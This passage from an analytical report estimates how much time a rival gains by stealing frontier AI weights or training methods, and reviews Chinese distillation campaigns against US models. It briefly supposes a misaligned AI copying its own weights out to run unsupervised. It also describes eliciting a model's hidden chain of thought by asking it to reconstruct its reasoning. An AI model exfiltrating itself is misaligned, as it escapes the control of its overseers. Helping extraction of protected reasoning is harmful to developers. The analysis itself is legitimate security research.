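Ord then imagines that training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while developers use a hundred times as much compute on each answer. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for the answers, and these would cost far more than the training if the thief used the model as widely as the leading companies use theirs.

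His appendix gives a simple way to check when that happens. Take a model with N weights. Training it on D tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) takes compute of roughly N × D. Answering d questions with I tokens each takes roughly N × d × I. Running the model therefore costs more than training it when

d × I > D

For a GPT-4-sized model, Ord uses D = 10^13 and I = 10^3, so running costs overtake training costs after about ten billion questions. If each answer is a hundred times longer, they do so after about a hundred million.

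Ord's round numbers put training a model of GPT-4's scale at about 10^25 operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took fifty times that, but it estimates that Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable than GPT-4 was, took less than 10^25. Better methods must account for much of Kimi K2.5's improvement over GPT-4. This is a problem for Ord's way of valuing a theft, because a follower who does not know those methods cannot get an equal model just by paying for the same amount of compute.

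Ord was right that inference would matter more. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and at launch it used its maximum effort by default. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so Ord's 10^13 tokens would cost $150 million. A company with hundreds of millions of users would generate that many quickly.

An intelligence agency might never spend close to as much on running a stolen model as its developer spent on training it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 with the best public models. At that price, ten thousand attempts would cost £650,000. Ord says that a user with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before the cost of running the model became noticeable next to the cost of training it. His argument is therefore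 much stronger for a company that wants to sell a stolen model to the public than for an agency that wants to use it on a few hundred targets.

A Chinese developer would pay about as much to run a stolen model as to run an equally good one it had trained itself. High running costs limit how much a thief can do with the model, but they do not change how many months the thief would otherwise have waited for one that good.

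Ord also considers what happens if developers use long reasoning during training instead. They can have a model reason at length, train it to reach the same answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017. When it searched through possible moves, it reached an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it still played at 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A thief who stole such a program's weights would have a professional-level player, but would need compute for the search that makes it stronger. Ord expects developers to use long reasoning both in training and in answering, so the weights of today's models are probably worth more than they would be if developers used it only in answering.

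### The chips needed to run a very large model

A model's weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips that run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. It uses only 104 billion of them, less than 4 percent, for each token, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. But different tokens need different weights, so all of them have to be in memory, and even a single user needs a set of expensive chips.

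AMD (2026) ran one copy of Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X chips. The vLLM guide lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips and recommends several machines for heavy use. Hyperstack used 32 older Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at $64 an hour. Renting that setup for a year would cost about $560,000, which is very little for a government.

Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more chips connected tightly as one system. It will run on fewer, but the chips have to exchange data constantly, and fast links between many of them make the system more efficient. A developer serving the public needs that efficiency, but an agency running a few copies for its own staff doesn't.

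The size of the leading closed models is secret, so Kimi K3 is only a stand-in, and a stolen model could need more or less memory. Moving a model to a different maker's chips would take some work, though probably not a prohibitive amount. The vLLM guide links to a version of Kimi K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Chinese thief would not necessarily need American hardware.

### China's supply of chips

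China has far less compute than the United States, but easily enough to run a stolen model. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the site's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it probably contains about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

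That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage in high-bandwidth memory, which very large models need, even higher at 73 times in 2026, narrowing to 11 times in 2028.

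Chinese companies also use chips from sources other than Huawei. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that counted Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The institute estimated China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, about one million of them used remotely in foreign data centres, and expected 8.8 million in 2027.

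A new American rule on rented chips is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). It took effect on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in one of 21 other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already in place if their owner later starts using them to serve such a company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

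The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to each data centre, or to several that share work. This makes it much harder to train a frontier model or serve millions of customers from abroad, but 750 chips could run about 23 copies of Kimi K3 in Hyperstack's setup. A thief would probably avoid foreign data centres anyway, since their operators now have a strong reason to find out who their customers are.

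Dividing each of these totals by the 32 chips in Hyperstack's setup gives a rough sense of scale. The figure for OpenAI, included for comparison, uses Epoch AI's conversion of the electric power of OpenAI's data centres into chips.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Copies of Kimi K3 it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperstack's test | 32 | 1 |
| Threshold of the US remote-access rule | 750 | 23 |
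| Horinger data centre | 81,000 | about 2,500 |
| All of OpenAI's data centres | 1.7 million | about 53,000 |
| All compute available to China | 4.6 million | about 144,000 |

The last column is approximate, because H100-equivalents measure how fast chips do arithmetic, and running a model this large depends at least as much on memory. Each copy can handle several users at once. One setup in the vLLM guide serves up to 56 requests at a time on 16 newer Nvidia chips.

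Most of China's chips are already in use, some of them by Chinese companies serving their own very large models. A company that swapped its model for a stolen one of similar size would need no extra chips. The chip shortage does more to stop China from training the next model than from running a stolen one.

### Serving, selling or publishing the model

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering a stolen model to the public. His example is Russia, which lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief with an unreleased model might undercut everyone for a while, but Banerjee expects the owner would then release its own best model and win the customers back. He concedes that corporate bureaucracy might slow the owner down.

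This argument is weaker for China, where companies already sell access to large models at low prices. For them the greater risk is getting caught. Banerjee describes how a developer could train its model to give a particular response to a secret phrase. If the developer suspected that a rival was selling its model, it could enter the phrase and check for that response. Retraining the model might remove the response, but a thief that didn't know the phrase could never be sure it was gone.

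Banerjee suggests that another government might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, though he is not confident the weights would be worth that much. He thinks only countries trying to build frontier AI themselves would be interested, and if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a free download would be nearly as good.

Activists who believe that AI should be free for everyone might publish the weights instead. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to do this because revealing that it had robbed an American company would harm its diplomatic relations. He also thinks activists are very unlikely to steal a model unless AI makes hacking so much easier that small groups can break into the leading developers.

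The last possibility on his list is that the model copies itself. An AI system whose aims differed from its developer's might send its own weights to outside computers to run there without supervision. Like any other thief, it would need suitable hardware. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the most advanced chips, so it could not run on an ordinary office computer.

### How many months a theft is worth

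By stealing a model, a thief gains the time it would otherwise have taken to get an equally good one. The illustrative example below compares thieves who are three, seven and twelve months behind the leader. It assumes that they progress as fast as the leader and that each needs a month to get the stolen model running.

If a thief is L months behind on the day of the theft, then t months later the stolen model is

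L − t

months ahead of the best model the thief would otherwise have had.

| Months since the theft | Thief 3 months behind | Thief 7 months behind | Thief 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model starts running) | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thief who started three months behind benefits for only two months, during which its model is on average one month ahead of what it could have built itself. The thief who started twelve months behind benefits for eleven months, with an average advantage of five and a half months. Multiplying the duration by the average advantage gives 2 for the first thief and 60.5 for the second. By that measure, a gap four times as long makes the theft worth about thirty times as much, because the advantage is larger and lasts longer.

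The three gaps roughly match an American rival, China, and a country whose own developers are further behind.

A thief whose own developers are twelve months behind gains less than the table suggests if it can download a free model that is only seven months behind. The theft then moves it forward by only seven months. Free models limit the gain this way for every government and company, however far behind its own developers are.

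The limit holds only if the free model can do the job. Commey counts the time until someone has an "adequate substitute" for a particular ability, and notes that a model might be able to find software flaws but not carry out an attack alone. Kimi K3's failure on the browser flaws in July is an example. An agency that wanted a model for that purpose would have gained more from a theft than the general gap between open and closed models suggests.

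Commey also shows how to combine several routes to a substitute when nobody knows which will come first. Each route has a rate, which is one divided by the average wait, and the rates add up. If the thief's own developers would need twelve months on average and a good enough free model would take seven, the average wait for whichever comes first is

1 / (1/12 + 1/7) ≈ 4.4 months

This is shorter than either wait alone because one route sometimes succeeds sooner than expected. The formula gives each route the same chance of success every month, however long the thief has already waited. AI progress is steadier than that, so the true figure is probably closer to seven months than to 4.4. In his own model, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years to find a substitute, but that number can't be used to value a theft because he counts theft as one of their routes.

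The table also assumes that the thief's developers progress as fast as the leader's. If a shortage of chips slowed them to three-quarters of that speed, a developer seven months behind would need more than nine months to reach the leader's present level. Export controls could therefore make a stolen model useful for longer, even though they leave the thief with fewer chips to run it on.

### Repeated theft

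After a single theft, the stolen model goes out of date as the leader improves its own. A thief that is seven months behind could reduce its lag by keeping its access and stealing the leader's newest model every three months. If each copy takes a month to get running, the thief is one month behind when it starts using a copy and four months behind just before the next one is ready. Its average lag falls from seven months to two and a half for as long as it can keep stealing.

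The time between thefts now determines how far the thief lags behind the owner, and the thief's own progress hardly matters. If the owner closes the breach, the lag grows by a month every month until it is back to seven months, unless the stolen models have helped the thief's researchers work faster.

A thief who wants to steal again has to hide the theft, which rules out most ways of selling the stolen model openly. Banerjee says attackers might have only "one chance", because the developer would tighten its security after the first theft. But he would not be surprised if they had many, since good security is difficult.

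### Released and unreleased models

A thief can usually buy access to a released model, if necessary through a disguised account. Stealing it adds secrecy, freedom from safeguards and the certainty that nobody can cut off access. Those are valuable to a military or intelligence agency, but a business that only wants good answers would gain very little.

Nobody outside the company can buy an unreleased model. Banerjee thinks stealing one has decent value, though mainly if it would speed up the thief's own AI research. The Cipher Brief also considers unreleased models the main risk to American interests.

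A thief can gain more from a stolen model if its developer delays the release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. A follower three months behind on public releases that stole the model at the start of that delay would have gained seven months instead of three, before subtracting the time needed to set it up. An American rival only one month behind would have gained five months instead of one.

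Until the owner releases the model, the thief is the only outsider who has it. After that, any customer can use the same abilities, and the thief keeps only the advantages of running its own copy.

Stealing a model earlier is not always better, because a model still in training may have finished only pretraining. The thief would then have to do the later training that makes it useful for long tasks.

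## How much time do stolen training methods save?

A thief that took a half-trained model could finish training it if it also had the developer's training methods. It could use those methods again in every model it trains afterwards, whereas a stolen finished model falls further behind every month. But the methods alone give the thief nothing to run until it has trained a model with them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Someone who obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to use, but the method would have made every language model they trained afterward much more useful.

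Stolen methods also let the thief do more with the chips it has. If a better method halves the compute needed to train a model, the thief's chips can do the work of twice as many, which matters most to a country short of chips. The gain comes quickly because better algorithms go straight into the next training run, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Better ways of running finished models cut costs immediately.

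Some of the most valuable methods are very short. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He gave no example, and he was asking for government help with security at the time. But RAND's experts made a similar point about attention, the mechanism central to nearly all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. They said that if it had been kept secret, it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

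A training method that is quick to describe can be expensive to discover, because finding it takes many experiments, most of which fail. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A thief who learns what worked and what didn't can skip much of the research.

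### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching a leading 2012 image-recognition system took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

Language models have improved faster. RAND reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the same paper, so it doesn't independently confirm RAND's figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

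Ho returned to the question with Denain and other colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), using a different method. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability, based on 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A more direct check, which they called "quite unreliable", gave a median of about tenfold, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

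One likely reason for the higher estimate is that the 2024 paper measured only how well models predict text. That measure misses gains from the training that follows pretraining, which account for much recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, interpreting OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to models that reason before answering.

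Training after pretraining usually needs much less compute, so a thief with few chips could use some of the most valuable recent methods.

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the best available when they came out. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods.

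Progress may also have sped up in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) measures the error OpenAI's models make when predicting text from the company's own code, after pretraining but before any further training. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of this, and progress in models' general abilities has not sped up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three- and sixfold a year are still the best-supported rates, but both are based mostly on older models and could be too low for the newest ones.

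### Converting newer methods into chips and months

*GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation, defines effective compute as compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods used. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, then methods d years newer than the thief's own multiply its effective compute by

r^d

If training methods become three times as efficient each year (r = 3), using methods that are half a year newer has the same effect as having 1.7 times as many chips, and using methods a year newer has the same effect as having three times as many. If they become six times as efficient each year (r = 6), the multiples are 2.4 and six.

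*GATE* calls this a simplification. The formula cannot account for new methods that let a model do things the old methods could not have achieved with any realistic number of extra chips.

A threefold gain in effective compute is worth less than a year of AI progress, because the leaders' models also improve through larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Together with methods that improve threefold, that makes effective compute grow fifteenfold a year. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, methods d years newer move the thief forward by

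d × ln r / (ln r + ln g)

years of overall progress, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses g = 5.

| How much newer the stolen methods are | Gain in effective compute, r = 3 | Gain in effective compute, r = 6 | Progress gained, r = 3 | Progress gained, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.4 months | 3.2 months |
| One year | 3 times | 6 times | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
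| Two years | 9 times | 36 times | 9.7 months | 12.6 months |

The slower compute grows, the closer the progress gained comes to the full age difference between the methods. Given Kaplan's figures for Claude, fivefold growth may be too high for recent models, so the months in the table are probably too low. A thief whose chip supply is not growing would save the full half year, one year or two years.

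These gains are smaller than the seven months that a thief seven months behind could gain by stealing weights, but they may last longer. The advantage from stolen weights shrinks to nothing over seven months. If the thief needs a month to get the model running, the remaining advantage lasts six months and averages three, and multiplying the two gives 18. A gain of 2.4 months from better methods would reach 29 on the same measure if it lasted a year.

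If a thief's researchers build on stolen training methods as quickly as they would have improved their own, the thief stays ahead of where it would have been without the theft. The advantage runs out, much as it does with stolen weights, if they would soon have invented the same methods anyway.

### Aschenbrenner's tenfold claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about its security, made a much larger estimate in 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), he wrote that stealing American methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He also argued that it was inconsistent for the United States to accept large costs to its own companies from export controls, which he thought raised China's compute costs perhaps threefold, while letting methods worth about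 as much leak out.

Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve a little over threefold a year, with further gains from getting more out of finished models. He expected American companies to be years ahead by the time they reached AGI, with a 10- to 100-fold advantage if they could keep their secrets.

The formula shows how far ahead they would have to be. A tenfold advantage takes

d = ln 10 / ln r

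which is 2.1 years of progress in methods at r = 3, and 1.3 years at r = 6. A hundredfold advantage takes 4.2 or 2.6 years.

Chinese developers do not seem to be that far behind. Suppose a Chinese company trails the American leader by seven months overall and trained its model with as much compute. The leader's better methods would then account for the whole gap. At the growth rates in the table, seven months of progress multiplies effective compute by 4.9 if r = 3, and by 7.3 if r = 6. At r = 3, the factor would reach ten only if the gap were about ten months, which is near the long end of current estimates.

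The Chinese company probably used less compute than the leader, so its methods are probably less than seven months behind. If it used half as much compute, the shortfall accounts for about three months of the seven-month gap, and stealing all the leader's methods would save about four. If it used a third as much, the theft would save two to three months. If it used a fifth as much, the shortfall would account for the whole gap at r = 3, and the theft would save no time.

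Two to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time a Chinese developer would save today by stealing all of a frontier developer's training methods. The estimate could be too low if Chinese models owe some of their quality to distillation from American ones, because Chinese developers' own methods would then lag further behind than their models do.

Aschenbrenner was forecasting a period when the leaders had kept their secrets for several years, so the small gap today doesn't refute him. He thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, and the gap fits that warning as well as it fits Chinese developers having done the research themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, assumed that China was already getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. Aschenbrenner pointed to the arrest of the Google engineer Linwei Ding and thought much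 more theft was probably going undetected, but one such case is weak evidence of theft on the scale Andreessen described.

### Leaks, and the cost of stopping them

Stealing a method gives a thief an advantage only for as long as it would otherwise have gone without it. RAND calls this period the method's shelf life and says it can range from weeks to years. If methods normally reach competitors within six months, stolen ones are at most six months newer than the thief's own, and the first row of the table shows the most the thief can gain.

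Methods often leak without anyone planning a theft. RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain a developer's methods. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversation or at conferences. They judged that even amateurs could learn secrets from former employees. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, that people talked about them at parties in San Francisco, and that a Chinese company could hire any of those people for $100 million.

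Publication used to spread methods too, but Aschenbrenner says the leading companies have stopped publishing their advances. They now guard even indirect evidence of their methods. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version of METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

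Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said in December that even publishing how much compute the company uses hurts it competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right about that, some methods stay secret long enough to give a company an advantage.

To keep methods secret, RAND mainly recommends dividing the research into compartments, so that one spy or one hacked account exposes only part of it. Its five levels of protection correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its scale for weights. At the fourth level, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At the fifth, researchers work in isolated buildings, cannot work from home, face travel restrictions and might live on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth the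 lost productivity, and RAND did not try to estimate how much any particular theft would be worth.

Aschenbrenner thinks tighter security is clearly worth it for the country even if it slows American research by 10 percent, because rivals would otherwise steal the research immediately. But a 10 percent slowdown loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would save a Chinese developer two months, the extra security makes up for that loss within the year only if it lowers the chance of a theft by at least 60 percentage points. If the theft would save five months, the threshold is 24 points. The case for security is stronger if the thief would keep stealing, or if the same measures also protect the weights.

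### Finding the same methods independently

Rivals can sometimes work out a method from the product. RAND cites the reasoning model as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and about four months later DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had trained it. RAND adds that DeepSeek's success came partly from distilling reasoning models, so DeepSeek may not have discovered the method entirely independently.

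In the same CFR interview, Amodei said DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the kind of engineering innovations that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google produce. This worried him, and it also means a Chinese developer would gain less from stealing those innovations. He called DeepSeek's low costs normal for the time, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year for everyone.

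Other methods, such as a subtle trick that keeps a long training run stable, leave no trace in the finished model. Competitors are less likely to guess these methods, which makes them better targets for a thief.

### Using someone else's methods

Only someone with enough compute, data and skilled engineers can use stolen methods. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code written for one company's machines, and its engineers leave part of the explanation unwritten. A government with no AI industry probably couldn't use such a system, though RAND points out that it could still sell what it stole. These obstacles matter much less for China, whose engineers already train models close to the frontier.

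Even a skilled thief with a smaller computing cluster may gain less than the leader did, because some methods work well only in very large training runs. Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text uses only part of the model, might improve efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. He suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from companies measuring new methods at their newest, largest scale.

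The thief would also need to steal the right methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published model recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 600,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, so the proportions at the frontier could be quite different. But if data matters nearly as much there, someone who stole only the model recipe would miss most of the gain. To get the rest, the thief would need the developer's rules for choosing and cleaning text, and either the same raw text or the time to collect its own.

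## How much have developers gained by copying a rival's model through its answers?

A developer can recreate some of a rival's training data without breaking in. It pays for access to the rival's model, asks a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an enormous scale, against the providers' terms. This adversarial distillation is the best-documented way of copying from frontier models, so it gives some evidence of how much time copying saves.

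### How one model learns from another

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner. A small model, the student, learned from the probabilities that a large model, the teacher, gave to every possible answer. For a language model, the possible answers are the possible next words. Suppose that after "the patient should take", the teacher gives "two" a probability of 50 percent, "one" 30 percent and "no" 20 percent. Training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

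−Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for each word w, and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the student learns from a single example that "one" was a reasonable choice and "no" was less likely.

A customer of a commercial service normally gets only the finished text, so if the text contains "two", the training can only make "two" more likely. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the 2015 technique impossible. What people now call distillation is closer to training one model on text that another wrote, known as synthetic data. Someone with stolen weights would see all the probabilities and could use the original technique.

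*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for a stronger model's output. A developer can have the stronger model write new problems and solutions, have it remove errors and duplicates from existing training data, or collect its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer. The stronger model can also grade the developer's own model during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever succeeded. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works properly after someone has rewritten it in another language.

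The chain of thought is especially valuable because it shows the student model how to solve a problem. Many American developers hide it for that reason, but rivals can still draw it out with careful questions. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how DeepSeek asked Anthropic's Claude model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

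Developers gain most when they are first training a model in a skill. A model that fails every problem of one kind has no successes to learn from, and good worked examples get it past that point. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls such data a "fantastic" help for starting to train reasoning, but argues that people have oversold the overall effect of distilling frontier models.

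### What the answers leave out

The worked examples are only the start of a model's later training. *How distillation is used today* (Lambert, August 2026) describes the long process that follows, in which the developer generates and filters more examples and then runs extensive reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. As developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, distillation has contributed a smaller share of a model's final ability.

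The answers are also hard to use well. Researchers have often found that adding a teacher's output unexpectedly made the student worse. Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and a smaller, less obvious one may work better. Some good teachers are open-weight models, which anyone can query freely.

*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, adds that a model's answers do not transfer its internal design or the techniques that make it cheap to run. It points out that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have made some of their best-known advances in these areas. The scholars have an interest in making that case, but DeepSeek published its designs, so anyone can check them.

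Distillation can't reproduce a whole model, but Toner says it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building one. A White House memorandum made a similar point in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). It said that foreign developers could not replicate the full abilities of American models this way, but could offer similar models at a lower price.

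### The campaigns that American companies reported

OpenAI told a congressional committee on February 12, 2026 that DeepSeek employees had used third-party services and disguised their location to collect ChatGPT's answers. On the same day, according to Fox News, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models. Google blamed private companies and state-aligned groups but did not name them.

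Anthropic published the most detailed report on February 23, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

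Anthropic traced the traffic through internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. A September report raised Alibaba's figure to more than 151 million between May and July and attributed more than 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

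The last column below turns the exchanges into an amount of text, using Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
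| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12 million | 120 to 300 billion |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so some exchanges may appear in both rows. Lambert's guess may also not suit the later campaigns.

These amounts are large for the later stages of training. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1, and Lambert's institute used 20 billion for Olmo 3. Pretraining uses far more text. Ord's round figure for a model of GPT-4's size was 10 trillion tokens, and only Alibaba's total is close to that. Claude's answers could have given most of these companies all the worked examples they needed, but only a small part of the text for pretraining.

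Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a real difference to its V4 model. The 12 million exchanges in July came after DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, so they can't have helped with that version.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the answers were used to train a model. Anthropic said in September that Moonshot had quietly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's replies. If Moonshot kept the exchanges, it also got real customers' questions. Lambert says good questions are often harder to get than good answers.

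Nobody can check Anthropic's figures without its records, and the company has long lobbied for tighter controls on China. But OpenAI and Google reported similar behaviour. The figures could well be too low, because Anthropic may see little of the traffic when customers use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon. Cloud companies promise to keep their customers' data private.

### The September advisory

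On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and the smaller developer StepFun. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. In February, Anthropic had told Fox News it had no evidence that the government was coordinating the campaigns, though the government could have known about them without coordinating them.

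The agencies inferred the "critical core" from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows that the companies thought the answers were worth having, but not how much the answers improved their models.

Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out before August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but the dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to use.

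The agencies also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. Both could be right. Moonshot could have started collecting answers within a day of Fable 5's release, as MiniMax did with an earlier Claude, but would have needed much longer to train on them. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation.

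### What Chinese papers and documents show

Chinese researchers have written openly about distilling American models. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reviewed dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) describes how a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Chinese models to drop their trained answers about who made them. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then replied that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 replied that OpenAI had created it.

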